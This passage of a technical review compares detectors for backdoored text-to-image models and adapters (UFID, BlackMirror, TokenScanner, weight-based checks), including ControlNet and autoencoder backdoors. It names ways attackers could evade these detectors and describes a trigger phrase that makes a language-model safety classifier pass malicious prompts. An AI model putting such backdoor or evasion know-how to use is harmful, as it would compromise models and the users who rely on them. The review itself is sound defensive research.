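Here $k$ is the number of pictures and $e_m$ is the embedding of picture $m$. Four pictures make six pairs. The table shows three cases with invented similarities, for the prompt "a dog on a beach" and three variations of it.

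| Case | Similarities of the six pairs | Sum | $D$ | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompt | 0.70, 0.62, 0.66, 0.58, 0.64, 0.60 | 3.80 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Target is a fixed image | 0.97, 0.95, 0.96, 0.94, 0.96, 0.95 | 5.73 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Target is a cat instead of the dog | 0.72, 0.60, 0.67, 0.59, 0.63, 0.61 | 3.82 | 0.32 | 0.64 |

The formula counts each pair once but divides by twice the number of pairs, so four identical pictures score 0.5 instead of 1. This doesn't affect which prompts score highest. A fixed image stands out, but the object swap doesn't, because four pictures of different cats on beaches vary about as much as four pictures of different dogs.

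UFID sets its threshold by generating pictures from 20 harmless prompts, computing each picture's average similarity to the others, and taking the highest average. These prompts are unrelated, whereas the score compares pictures from variations of one prompt, which share most of their words. On a general-purpose model, pictures from variations of a harmless prompt could easily be more alike than pictures of a kitchen and a mountain, and UFID would then flag the harmless prompt.

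This problem may not have shown up in the original tests. For text triggers, Guan and colleagues used versions of Stable Diffusion v1.4 that they had fine-tuned on celebrity faces or Pokémon, so pictures from unrelated prompts already looked alike. The AUROC was about 0.95 for VillanDiffusion's fixed image, 0.90 for the version of Rickrolling that replaces the whole prompt, 0.87 for the one that changes the style, and 0.81 for a personalization backdoor. On models that take only noise, the AUROC averaged 0.99 or higher, close to *TERD*'s perfect scores in the same comparison. The choice of encoder mattered for text triggers. Replacing CLIP with an encoder trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, cut the AUROC on VillanDiffusion from 0.94 to 0.64.

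Guan and colleagues also prove that harmless pictures stay more varied than backdoored ones after the change to the input. But the proof assumes that the harmless pictures were more varied to begin with, so it doesn't explain why a backdoor would reduce variety. The proof also uses added noise as strong as the original noise, while UFID adds noise at about 1% of that strength.

### Why partial changes escape

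Guan and colleagues tried to evade UFID by mixing some harmless pictures into a backdoor's target images, which made the backdoor's output more varied. This made detection less effective, but the output soon stopped resembling the intended image. An attacker who only wants to swap an object doesn't face this trade-off, because the rest of the scene varies anyway.

In *BlackMirror*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the average similarity between pictures separately for harmless and triggered prompts. With VillanDiffusion's fixed image, it rose from 0.82 for harmless prompts to 0.94 for triggered ones. With BadT2I's swap of a dog for a cat, it rose only from 0.748 to 0.757, and BadT2I's patch and style backdoors raised it by less than 0.02. *PEPPER* (2025), which describes a defence that rewrites prompts, also notes that UFID is less effective when an attack changes only part of the image.

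Guan and colleagues had found the same weakness on BadT2I. They suggested adding a second score, which rises as the CLIP match between prompt and image gets worse. With it, they reported AUROCs of 0.94 for the object swap, 0.90 for the patch and 0.86 for the style. The patch result is surprising because when Li and colleagues tested BadT2I, the average match was 0.3206 for harmless prompts and 0.3203 for prompts that triggered the patch, which leaves such a score almost no difference to detect.

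A single prompt-image similarity score is probably too coarse to detect a backdoor. For example, a caption about a dog asleep on a bed near a window still fits a picture of a cat asleep in the same place fairly well.

### Listing what should be in the picture

BlackMirror compares the prompt and the image one object at a time. A language model lists the objects in the prompt. A vision-language model, which answers written questions about pictures, then lists the objects in the image five times. BlackMirror keeps only the objects that appear in at least three of those five lists, to remove trivial background details.

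The language model then matches the two lists, treating synonyms as the same object, and sorts the objects into three groups: safe objects are in both the prompt and the picture, new objects are only in the picture, and lost objects are only in the prompt. If the prompt is "a dog with a red ball beside a fence" and the picture shows a cat, a ball, a fence and a tree, then the ball and the fence are safe, the cat and the tree are new, and the dog is lost.

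Most pictures contain something that the prompt didn't mention, so new and lost objects are only possible signs of a backdoor. BlackMirror next removes some of the safe objects from the prompt at random and generates five more pictures from the shortened versions. A tree that appeared by chance in the first picture will probably be missing from some of the others, but the cat should appear in all of them if a backdoor put it there.

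For each suspect object $o$ and each new picture $i$, BlackMirror asks the vision-language model whether the picture contains the object. It converts the model's raw scores for the answers "yes" and "no" into a probability of "yes", $s^{(i)}(o)$. The stability score is the average over the $N$ pictures:

$$s_{\text{new}}(o)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s^{(i)}(o),\qquad s_{\text{lost}}(o)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(1-s^{(i)}(o)\big)$$

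The prompt's final score is the highest score of any suspect, and BlackMirror flags the prompt if that score exceeds 0.999. In the example, the tree might get probabilities of 0.98, 0.02, 0.91, 0.01 and 0.05, for an average of 0.39. The cat might get 0.9998 in every picture, so BlackMirror would flag the prompt.

This threshold is very strict. If the vision-language model's confidence in the cat were only 99% for one of the five pictures, the average would fall to about 0.998 and the cat would no longer count. An attacker could exploit this by making the backdoor less reliable. If the target appeared in 90% of triggered pictures, independently each time, it would appear in all five only 59% of the time.

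The threshold also depends on the confidence scores of one vision-language model. On BadT2I's object swap, raising the threshold from 0.999 to 0.9999 cut recall from about 90% to 50%, while lowering it to 0.9 raised the false positive rate from 14% to 36%. Li and colleagues chose the threshold by experimenting on the same kinds of backdoor they used for evaluation. A defender who replaced the vision-language model would probably have to choose the threshold again.

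BlackMirror runs two more checks in parallel. One looks for any region of the picture that seems pasted in, and the other identifies the picture's artistic style. If a result doesn't fit the prompt, BlackMirror repeats that check on the five extra pictures. It reports a backdoor if any of the three checks raises a flag.

### BlackMirror's results

Li and colleagues tested eight backdoors in Stable Diffusion v1.5. They report using 200 prompts per case, half of them with triggers. The table gives F1, with the false positive rate in brackets.

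| Backdoor | Target | UFID | BlackMirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | Dog becomes cat | 0.67 (52%) | 0.87 (14%) |
| EvilEdit | Cat becomes zebra | 0.61 (38%) | 0.86 (10%) |
| Personalization backdoor | Dog becomes cat | 0.63 (52%) | 0.98 (0%) |
| Rickrolling | Dog becomes cat | 0.95 (60%) | 0.98 (4%) |
| VillanDiffusion | Fixed image | 0.91 (0%) | 0.80 (28%) |
| BadT2I | Patch | 0.69 (60%) | 0.91 (16%) |
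| Rickrolling | Black-and-white style | 0.63 (68%) | 0.91 (20%) |
| BadT2I | Black-and-white style | 0.71 (60%) | 0.86 (28%) |
| Average | | 0.723 (48.8%) | 0.895 (15.1%) |

On the first three object swaps, UFID did no better than the 0.67 that a detector gets by flagging every prompt. Its good result on Rickrolling fits the earlier explanation. That attack replaces the meaning of the whole prompt, so the pictures come out alike even though the table lists it as an object swap. (The 0.95 is probably a slip, because the precision and recall in the same paper give 0.89.)

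In the same test, NaviT2I had access to neuron activations and scored an F1 of 0.871, slightly below BlackMirror's average, but it had fewer false alarms, at 9.3%. When Li and colleagues used BlackMirror's vision-language model directly as a detector, the average F1 was 0.69, so BlackMirror's improvement over UFID doesn't come only from having a capable model.

The persistence check is the main safeguard against false alarms. Without it, the false positive rate averaged 93% and reached 100% for seven of the eight backdoors. Using five extra pictures instead of one also cut the false positive rate on VillanDiffusion from 56% to 28%, with little improvement beyond five.

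The paper's text gives false alarm rates below 5% on object swaps, but its table shows 14.3% for BadT2I and 10.3% for EvilEdit. These percentages also appear to come from 50 prompts per case, not 200, since 14.29% is 4 out of 28 and 10.34% is 3 out of 29. With so few prompts, 4 false alarms out of 28 would be consistent with a true rate from about 4% to 33%.

Li and colleagues counted a triggered prompt as harmless if it failed to produce the target, which probably explains the uneven denominators. On VillanDiffusion, the percentages fit 18 triggered and 32 harmless prompts, so about seven of the "harmless" ones may have contained the trigger. Some of the nine false alarms there could therefore have been justified warnings.

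On a second set of targets, BlackMirror's averages were similar, with an F1 of 0.885 and a false positive rate of 11%, while UFID's F1 fell to 0.587. BlackMirror did worst on a BadT2I backdoor that turns motorbikes into bicycles, catching only 52% of triggered prompts. This may be because BlackMirror instructs its language model to treat two objects as the same if one is a kind of the other or if they usually look alike, which could easily cover a motorbike and a bicycle. An attacker who chose a target close to the original object would benefit from this leniency, although such a swap would also do less harm.

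Independent evidence on BlackMirror is still limited. When Li and colleagues tested NDDL in September 2026, the only black-box method in their comparison was UFID.

### What these error rates mean for a service

Suppose a service handles a million prompts a day, and 100 of them contain a trigger. At its average rates, BlackMirror would catch about 95 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 150,000 harmless prompts. Only about one flag in 1,600 would be correct. The service could not refuse all the flagged requests, and nobody could review them by hand.

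The flags would be more useful in aggregate. BlackMirror reports which object was new or missing, so an operator could count how often the same mismatch occurs with the same words in the prompt. If prompts containing "beautiful cat" repeatedly produced a zebra instead of a cat, that would be worth investigating. Ordinary biases also cause recurring mismatches, so the operator would need to compare the counts with those from another model.

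A flag is also not proof of an attack, because some developers put backdoors into their own models as watermarks, to prove ownership if somebody copies them. *Cert-LAS* (2026) shows that a black-box audit can reveal these as well. The audit first looks for a word that is unlikely in its context, then removes it and measures how much the similarity among the generated images changes. Because it compares two versions of the same prompt, it doesn't need one threshold that suits every subject. But the first step would probably miss a trigger like "beautiful cat", because neither word is unusual in that context.

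The extra computation is another obstacle. BlackMirror needs five extra pictures for every prompt that has a suspect object, and almost every prompt has one, so screening all requests would take about six times as much image generation. Li and colleagues measured 25.5 seconds per prompt for BlackMirror and 24.0 for UFID on two RTX 3090 graphics cards, so analyzing the pictures in BlackMirror adds little to the time needed to generate them. A service could reduce the delay by generating UFID's variations at the same time, but with BlackMirror it has to examine the first picture before it can choose which words to remove.

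Both methods need a prompt that activates the backdoor. Someone who has downloaded a model could run the test in advance on a few hundred prompts, which would keep the computation and the false alarms manageable, but if the trigger is a rare character, a few hundred ordinary prompts will almost certainly not contain it.

### Targets that nobody thought to list

BlackMirror assumes that the defender knows which types of target exist. Its question about style offers six choices: oil painting, watercolor, sketch, black-and-white, cyberpunk and pixel art. All the style targets in its tests (black-and-white, pixel art and oil painting) are on this list, so the results provide little evidence of whether it can detect a backdoor that imitates, for instance, Picasso. A defender could easily add more styles, but each one would create another chance of a false alarm.

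Backdoors are harder to detect when they change only details the prompt leaves open. Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024), in *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, made the words "president" and "writing" together produce a bald president with a red tie. The picture matches the prompt, so a user has no reason to complain. BlackMirror might list the tie as a new object, but baldness isn't an object. The persistence check could also fail. The president is in both the prompt and the picture, so BlackMirror would treat "president" as safe and might remove it, which would deactivate the backdoor and make the tie disappear. BlackMirror's assumption that safe words are not part of the trigger is much more reasonable for object swaps than for backdoors of this kind.

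Biases like these are also hard to recognise from a single picture, because a clean model sometimes produces the same features. In tests on SDXL with varied prompts, Naseh and colleagues found the target features in 65% of the backdoored model's pictures of a president writing and in 12% of the clean model's. For another backdoor, which makes Chinese people who are eating look old, the rates were 69% and 44%.

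*AutoDebias* (Cai, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) looks for such biases by counting. A vision-language model examines several pictures from one kind of prompt and lists features that the prompt didn't specify. The method reports a feature if it appears at least three times and its frequency exceeds the expected frequency by more than 0.6. Across 17 backdoors, accuracy rose from 68% with three pictures to 92% with ten. For facial features such as a mustache or blue eyes, accuracy was only 73% with ten pictures.

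These scores come from an easier task than detection. Cai and colleagues had people select pictures that clearly showed the bias, and they report no false positive rate on clean models. Their threshold would also miss weaker biases. If the expected frequency were the clean model's rate, the excess would be 0.53 for the president and 0.25 for the old person, and neither would reach the threshold.

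*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) describes a way to name hidden content without a list of categories. The method starts with a suspicious prompt and its pictures, then searches for a short sequence of tokens to add to the prompt so that it matches the pictures as closely as possible, on average, according to CLIP. For the president, a good result would be words like "bald" and "red tie". This could help an auditor interpret suspicious pictures, but the auditor first has to find a prompt that produces them.

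### No assumption about the altered component

UFID and BlackMirror don't assume that the backdoor is in a particular component. They can detect it whether it is in the text encoder, the denoiser or a LoRA adapter, as long as it changes the image in a way they can recognise. They also work on models without a U-Net, and the user doesn't need to know which model is running. This is an advantage over methods that examine one network when a pipeline combines files from several people the user doesn't know.

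If the trigger were the presence of another component, UFID would have the same calibration problem as NaviT2I and SET. If every prompt produced the same fixed image, UFID's threshold would rise to the maximum and no prompt could exceed it. BlackMirror could still flag the mismatch, because it compares each image with its prompt and uses a threshold chosen in advance. Removing words from the prompt would not deactivate the backdoor.

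But harmless components can cause persistent mismatches too. A LoRA adapter that the user installed to produce watercolors may turn every picture into a watercolor, even when the prompt doesn't mention the style. BlackMirror would flag those pictures. To avoid this, the defender would have to supply a description of what each component is supposed to do, and the only one available may be by the component's author.

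## Can a single component be checked before it is used?

Checking a single component before it is used can find some backdoors, but the checks are much better for some components than for others. The best check is for LoRA adapters. *TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) caught 97% of backdoored image adapters without knowing their triggers, but wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones. Defenders can measure changes to a text encoder if they have a clean copy to compare it with. They have very few ways to check ControlNets and autoencoders.

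### What a pass shows

A defender can run a component, alone or in an otherwise clean pipeline, and look for wrong output. Finding none shows only that the component worked correctly with the inputs and other components used in the test. If the trigger is a phrase that appears in 0.1% of ordinary prompts, a test with 500 random prompts would miss it about 61% of the time ($0.999^{500} \approx 0.61$). Testing a component alone or with clean ones would also miss a backdoor that activates only in combination with other compromised components.

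A defender can also examine a component's weights without running it. This needs no trigger, but passing the check shows only that the weights resemble those of components the defender already trusts. An exact match is much stronger evidence. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, notes that users can verify a published base model by its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. For example, the hash can show whether a file uploaded as the standard CLIP text encoder is identical to the original. Users can't check a fine-tuned encoder or a new adapter this way, because there is no published original to compare it with.

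### Text encoders: distortion around the target

A backdoor in a text encoder can damage images generated from prompts that don't contain the trigger. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, studied encoders backdoored with the Rickrolling attack, including one whose trigger turns pictures black-and-white. Without the trigger, the prompt "a black and white photo of a cat" produced a colour picture, because the backdoor had distorted the embeddings of that style.

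Their semantic drift score compares the embeddings that a clean and a suspect encoder give to the same prompt $x$:

$$\text{SDS}(x) = 1 - \cos\big(f_{\text{clean}}(x),\, f_{\text{bd}}(x)\big)$$

If the clean embedding were $(1, 0)$ and the suspect one $(0.8, 0.6)$, the cosine would be 0.8 and the drift 0.2. For each target, Chen and Zhu compared 120 related prompts with 120 neutral ones. The average drift was 9.4 times as high for related prompts as for neutral ones when the target was black-and-white, 3.2 times when it was blur, and 1.5 times when it was a dog.

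Their explanation is geometric. Training pulls triggered prompts towards the target's embedding and tries to hold ordinary prompts in place. The target itself therefore moves little, but the region around it stretches. Let $\Delta f(x) = f_{\text{bd}}(x) - f_{\text{clean}}(x)$ be the shift of a prompt, and let $x_0$ be a prompt near the target. For a small change $\delta$,

$$\Delta f(x_0+\delta) \approx \Delta f(x_0) + J\,\delta$$

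where the matrix $J$ describes how quickly the shift changes from one prompt to the next. Chen and Zhu estimate the size of this effect by averaging, over several close variants $x_i$ of the prompt, the ratio

$$\frac{\|\Delta f(x_i)-\Delta f(x_0)\|}{\|f_{\text{clean}}(x_i)-f_{\text{clean}}(x_0)\|}$$

Suppose replacing "black and white photo" with "grayscale photo" moves the clean embedding by 0.5 and changes the shift by 0.3. The ratio is then 0.6. These ratios were higher around the target style than around neutral prompts, and more of the variation lay along two directions, so the distortion doesn't look like random noise.

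This damage barely shows in standard quality tests because few of their prompts concern the target. Struppek and colleagues had reported that the average CLIP match between prompts and pictures fell only from about 0.30 to 0.28. For prompts about black-and-white pictures, Chen and Zhu found drops of up to 0.10, about a third of the clean score. With the dog target, the CLIP match did not differ significantly between related and neutral prompts, so a defender looking only at pictures would probably miss the damage.

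The drift score requires a clean copy of the encoder, and it isn't yet a detector. Chen and Zhu give no threshold or error rates, and they knew the target when they chose the related prompts. A defender, who wouldn't know the target, would have to measure drift over a wide range of concepts and look for a cluster. Harmless fine-tuning might also produce a cluster, for instance if the encoder was trained on black-and-white photography. Chen and Zhu's harmless comparison doesn't rule this out, because it used an encoder fine-tuned on general captions and tested on general prompts.

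Some backdoors also leave the encoder's weights unchanged. The personalization backdoor that only adds an entry to the dictionary barely reduced how well images matched ordinary prompts. A defender could see the extra entry in the file, but harmless personalization also adds entries.

### Pipelines with several text encoders

Stable Diffusion 3 has three text encoders: CLIP-L with about 120 million parameters, CLIP-G with about 700 million, and T5-XXL with about 4.8 billion. In *Tuning Just Enough*, Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put a backdoor with the same trigger into each encoder separately, then ran the pipeline with every combination of altered and clean encoders to find the smallest set of altered encoders that worked as well as all three.

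| Target | Smallest set of altered encoders | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | CLIP-L, CLIP-G and T5-XXL | 98% |
| Style | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 100% |
| Object | CLIP-G | 100% |
| Action between two objects | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 76% |

These sets are not the minimum for doing harm. Altering only the two CLIP encoders still replaced the whole picture in 70% of cases.

A defender who checks only one text encoder can easily pick the wrong one. Someone who inspects T5-XXL because it holds about 85% of the text-encoder parameters may find it clean while the other encoders swap objects, styles or actions. Checking only CLIP-L would miss the object swap.

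For this type of backdoor, checking each encoder's output is better than checking the pipeline's images. With the style target, a defender who puts the altered CLIP-L into an otherwise clean pipeline and types the trigger might see little wrong in the images, because this attack needs both CLIP encoders for its full effect. Comparing the encoder's embeddings with those of a clean CLIP-L should still reveal the change, since Chen and colleagues trained each encoder separately to give triggered prompts the target's embedding.

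A small adapter file, rather than a replacement encoder, could carry the alteration, because low-rank changes worked about as well as full fine-tuning while training less than 0.2% as many parameters.

### Scanning an image adapter for its trigger

Adapters that change the text encoder are common. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) collected data on 63,288 public image adapters. Of the approximately 13,000 with detailed training records, half included text encoder training.

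TokenScanner covers both the text encoder and the denoiser. It relies on the fact that a trigger usually appears in many of the training prompts, so the weight changes it causes accumulate in one direction. For a key or value matrix in cross-attention, Liu and Zhang approximate the adapter's total change as

$$\Delta W \approx -\eta\Big(\sum_i \delta_i\Big)\,\bar h^{\top}$$

where $\bar h$ is the part of the trigger's embedding that stays the same from prompt to prompt, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\delta_i$ is the error signal from training example $i$. When the adapter processes a token with embedding $h$, the size of its response is proportional to $|\bar h \cdot h|$. If $\bar h = (1, 0)$, a trigger with embedding $(0.9, 0.1)$ gets a response nine times as large as an unrelated word with embedding $(0.1, 0.9)$.

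The scanner inserts every token in CLIP's dictionary into four templates, such as "a photo of [token]". For the denoiser, a token's score is the median of $\|\Delta W_K h\|\,\|\Delta W_V h\|$ over templates and layers. For the text encoder, the score is the distance between the token's embeddings with and without the adapter. This resembles Chen and Zhu's drift measure, but it is used to find the trigger instead of damage around the target.

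A backdoored adapter should react strongly to a few tokens. TokenScanner therefore divides the sum of the five highest denoiser scores by the sum of the twenty highest. This ratio is 0.25 if all twenty scores are equal, and 50/65, or about 0.77, if five tokens score 10 and the other fifteen score 1. For the text encoder, TokenScanner uses the largest shift. It then ranks both results against those of harmless reference adapters and flags an adapter in roughly the top 10%, so its false positive rate is around 10% by design.

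Liu and Zhang tested 840 backdoored adapters, 120 for each of seven settings, and 840 popular public ones. TokenScanner detected every Rickrolling and MasqLoRA adapter but only 80% of the VillanDiffusion adapters. A scan took at most 3.4 seconds on Stable Diffusion v1.5, not counting loading and setup. They also tested NaviT2I, giving it a prompt that contained the correct trigger for each backdoored adapter. It detected 73% of the backdoored adapters and wrongly flagged 26% of the harmless ones.

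Public adapters might differ from the ones Liu and Zhang trained in ways unrelated to backdoors. To control for this, they made harmless adapters with the same training settings as the backdoored ones for six of the seven attack settings, and TokenScanner flagged none of them. The result is less certain for adapters that change only the text encoder, because public examples are so scarce that Liu and Zhang trained 60 of the 200 reference adapters themselves.

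The scan also ranks possible trigger tokens, and the top five included a token from the real trigger for 99.4% of backdoored adapters. A reviewer could generate pictures with those five tokens and inspect the results. Many harmless adapters also have an activation word, which produces the subject they were made for, so the reviewer would have to decide whether the pictures show what the adapter was supposed to add.

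There are three main limits to these results:

- The main tests used Stable Diffusion v1.5, but in Africa and colleagues' survey only 4% of adapters were for that model, while 69% were for FLUX, a newer family.
- TokenScanner worked on two other image generators with one exception. The trigger "pass=9071" raised the scores of more than 900 neighbouring tokens, which made the top five look unremarkable. Widening the top group to 1,000 tokens restored detection, but a defender wouldn't know in advance to do this.
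- The scan tries one token at a time. A trigger that consists of a sentence structure, like IBA's, may have no single token to find, and none of the seven settings used one.

An attacker might also weaken the signal by putting the trigger in fewer training prompts. Liu and Zhang found that the trigger generally ranks higher the more often it appears in training. But this would probably also make the backdoor less reliable.

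They also built a version that checks individual prompts and can examine full models by subtracting the weights of a clean copy. Its average AUROC over 15 backdoors was 0.99, compared with 0.87 for NaviT2I and 0.80 for SET in the same test. On EvilEdit, it scored above 0.99, while NaviT2I scored 0.73. Access to a clean copy seems to help a lot. The weakest results were on MasqLoRA, where it caught 69% of triggered prompts when the target was an object and 76% when it was a style, because the adapters' legitimate activation words also produced strong responses.

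### Reading what an adapter was trained to draw

Africa and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, had a different reason to look at weights. They wanted to identify adapters made to produce child sexual abuse material, which a platform may not be able to check lawfully by generating pictures. Their idealised model of an adapter's change to one matrix is

$$\Delta W = \gamma\, w\, a^{\top}, \qquad \Delta W x = \gamma\,(a^{\top}x)\,w$$

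Here $a$ determines which inputs activate the change, $w$ is what the adapter then adds, and $\gamma$ is its strength. The first left singular vector of $\Delta W$ gives the direction of $w$ even when $a$ is unknown. In principle, this reveals the target even if the trigger stays hidden.

All the paper's tests used harmless stand-ins. The researchers trained 60 adapters to generate faces of a certain age group only when given a trigger, and 60 to generate them without one. A classifier reading the singular vectors identified the age group with an AUROC of 1.00 for the adapters without a trigger and 0.83 for those with one, falling to 0.68 for the hardest of the three age groups. The paper compares 0.83 with a chance level of 0.33, but chance for AUROC is 0.5, so the result is weaker than that comparison suggests.

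The classifier also separated triggered adapters from open ones perfectly using their weights. This result may not hold for other backdoors, because the triggered adapters had also trained on an extra set of ordinary pictures, and the classifier could have detected the effect of that training.

The method works best when the defender already knows what to look for. When Africa and colleagues searched for unusual adapters without giving the detector information about age, it did no better than chance on the age adapters. They did not test stacked adapters or changes to the text encoder. The method worked on SDXL and FLUX, with a separate classifier for each.

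### Checks built for language-model adapters

Researchers have developed several other adapter checks on language models but have not tested them on diffusion models. One is Lelle's behavioural detector, from May 2026. The adapters in the study classify prompts as malicious or harmless, and the backdoor makes them label a malicious prompt harmless when the prompt begins with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard. The detector puts 21 phrases in front of malicious prompts and measures how often each changes the label.

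The method caught all 30 backdoored adapters when the phrases included other RFC references, even without the exact trigger. When the phrases included no RFC references, its two measures caught 83% and 87% of the backdoored adapters. It raised no false alarms, but it was tested on only four clean adapters. One of the two measures failed entirely against a longer trigger made of common words. The method would be difficult to apply to images without knowing the target, because the detector has to count wrong answers.

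Weight checks on language models give conflicting results. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) summarise an adapter in 20 numbers, such as the size of the change in each attention matrix and how much of it lies along one direction. Their classifier made no errors on three model families, each with 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters, but it had trained on adapters with the same two triggers. They found concentration along one direction more informative than size. Lelle found the opposite, and some concentration measures performed close to chance. Lelle's best measure of size separated clean from backdoored adapters perfectly on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but its AUROC fell to 0.65 on a 7-billion-parameter one. A rule learned on one language model may therefore fail on another, and there is even less reason to expect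 it to work on an image generator.

*LoRA-Patch* (2026) compares adapted language models with a trusted base model, using the internal direction associated with refusing harmful requests. Five backdoored adapters shifted this direction more than a clean adapter did. Image generators have no obvious equivalent of that direction, but comparing with a trusted base also helped TokenScanner.

### ControlNets

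A ControlNet takes a control image as well as a prompt, and the trigger can be in that image, where detectors that examine prompts won't find it. In *Losing Control* (Lapid and Dubin, 2025), the trigger is a small logo in the corner of the control image, and it makes the model produce a fixed explicit image regardless of the prompt.

The paper's conclusion gives a success rate of over 90% with 1% of the training data poisoned (ten pictures out of a thousand). That is roughly right for ImageNet, where the rates were 91% on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 90% on v2. On a set of celebrity faces, the rates were 64% on v1.5 and 98% on v2. Poisoning more of the data didn't always raise the rate, and on v2 the rate for faces fell to 74% when the poisoned share rose to 5%. With 100 test pictures per dataset, some of this variation could be due to chance.

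The backdoor depended heavily on the strength setting, which controls how much the ControlNet influences the picture. Below 0.4, the backdoor almost never produced explicit content, even with the logo present. As the strength rose above 0.5, it quickly became reliable in most settings. A defender who tested the ControlNet at 0.3 could therefore use the correct trigger and still miss the backdoor.

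Lapid and Dubin call for dedicated detectors for this kind of input but don't offer one. UFID might detect that the generated picture stays the same when the prompt changes. But a control picture also makes harmless generated pictures more alike, because it fixes their layout, so UFID would at least need a new threshold.

### The autoencoder

An autoencoder's encoder doesn't run when a pipeline makes a picture from a prompt and random noise, so no test based on ordinary prompts can reveal a backdoor in it. The encoder does run when someone checks a picture for a watermark that was added as a pattern in the starting noise. The checker recovers the pattern by encoding the picture and running the denoising process backwards.

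In *Robust Watermarks Meet Backdoored Models*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026) altered the encoder so that this recovery fails when the picture contains a faint trigger. Across three image generators and three watermarking schemes, an average of 94.6% of triggered pictures escaped detection. The altered encoders still recognised 94.4% of watermarked pictures without the trigger, so a routine test of the watermark would look normal.

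Liu and colleagues tried 17 defences, and none reliably detected or removed the backdoor without damaging watermark detection. One was a classifier trained on 100 clean encoders and 100 with this same backdoor. When tested on 40 new encoders, it called them all clean, although 20 had the backdoor. Sorting the encoder's activations into two groups separated triggered from ordinary pictures no better than guessing.

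Replacing the encoder worked better. When the checker used a different encoder of the same design, 30% to 35% of triggered pictures escaped detection, and ordinary watermarks remained detectable. With a trigger designed to carry over between encoders, 55% to 62% escaped. The backdoor may not be the cause of these escapes, because for one of the schemes, the trigger alone let pictures escape an unaltered encoder 31.6% of the time, the same rate as after the replacement. Swapping in a trusted encoder therefore probably removes the backdoor, but it leaves the watermark vulnerable to specially altered pictures.

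## How comparable are the published detection scores?

Published detection scores are only loosely comparable. In one 2026 paper, T2IShield has an AUROC of 0.86 on EvilEdit. In another, its two tests score 0.36 and 0.45, which is worse than guessing.

The table collects scores for T2IShield, UFID and NaviT2I, which later papers often use as baselines. Three separate groups, each with a first author named Li, ran the later tests: Li and colleagues built SET, Li and colleagues built NDDL, and Li and colleagues built BlackMirror. The detector's name identifies each test below. (Zhai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NaviDet*, described an earlier version of NaviT2I under that name.)

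All the models are versions of Stable Diffusion. Where T2IShield has two scores, the first is for FTT and the second for CDA. A dash means no score.

| Detector | Test | Model, share triggered | Measure, threshold rule | Rickrolling | BadT2I | EvilEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield | Own paper | v1.4, 50% | F1, set on known backdoors | 0.95, 0.91 | – | – |
| T2IShield | SET | v1.4, 50% | AUROC, none needed | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.72, 1.00 | 0.36, 0.45 |
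| T2IShield | NDDL | v1.5, 50% | AUROC, none needed | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| T2IShield | BlackMirror | v1.5, 56–70% | F1, not stated in main text | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| UFID | Own paper | Fine-tuned v1.4, share doesn't matter | AUROC, none needed | 0.90 | 0.94, with a second score added | – |
| UFID | SET | v1.4, 50% | AUROC, none needed | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| UFID | NDDL | v1.5, 50% | AUROC, none needed | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
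| UFID | BlackMirror | v1.5, 50–70% | F1, not stated in main text | 0.89, corrected | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| NaviT2I | Own paper | v1.4, 50% | AUROC, none needed | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| NaviT2I | SET | v1.4, 50% | AUROC, none needed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| NaviT2I | NDDL | v1.5, 50% | AUROC, none needed | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| NaviT2I | BlackMirror | v1.5, 50% | F1, not stated in main text | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.69 |

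A shared benchmark could settle some of these disagreements, but BackdoorDM, which Lin and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, doesn't settle them. Its February 2025 version tests T2IShield only on how well it repairs a model, and leaves out UFID and NaviT2I.

### Different prompts, different scores

Some results are similar across papers. On Rickrolling, NaviT2I classified 91% of prompts correctly in its own paper and 88% in both the SET and NDDL tests. Its recall and false positive rate in the BlackMirror test give an accuracy of 92%. Its accuracy on EvilEdit varied more, from 61% in the SET test to 95% in the NDDL test, with 72% in both its own paper and the BlackMirror test.

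The choice of prompts probably explains part of the spread in scores. The SET paper used 500 random MS-COCO captions as harmless prompts and inserted the trigger into 500 other captions that mentioned a cat. The NDDL paper took prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of real users' prompts. The BlackMirror paper used a language model to write prompts in the style of Flickr captions. User prompts are often long lists of subjects and style terms, while a caption is usually one short sentence. That difference alone could change how attention is distributed across the words, which is what T2IShield measures.

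On EvilEdit, the BlackMirror test broadly agrees with the SET test. T2IShield caught 43% of the triggered prompts in the BlackMirror test and wrongly flagged 73% of the harmless ones, so it did worse than guessing, as it did in the SET test. Its high score in the NDDL test is the outlier. Running T2IShield on a clean model with the same two sets of prompts would be a useful control. If it still separated them, it would be reacting to the prompts and not to the backdoor.

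UFID's results on Rickrolling are harder to explain. Its AUROC was 0.90 in its own paper, on models that Guan and colleagues had fine-tuned on narrow sets of pictures, but 0.37 in the SET test, on the general model. Its accuracy there was between 50% and 52% on every attack except VillanDiffusion, so it probably classified nearly all prompts the same way. In the BlackMirror test, UFID flagged every triggered Rickrolling prompt but also 60% of the harmless ones. Its threshold comes from only 20 harmless prompts, which could make its classifications unstable, but this can't explain the low AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

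One attack name can also cover several backdoors. In the TNC-Detect test, changing only the trigger of BadT2I's patch backdoor moved NaviT2I's accuracy by 17 percentage points. The BlackMirror scores for BadT2I in the table are for a backdoor that turns a dog into a cat, while NaviT2I's own score is for the patch backdoor.

### An AUROC that follows accuracy

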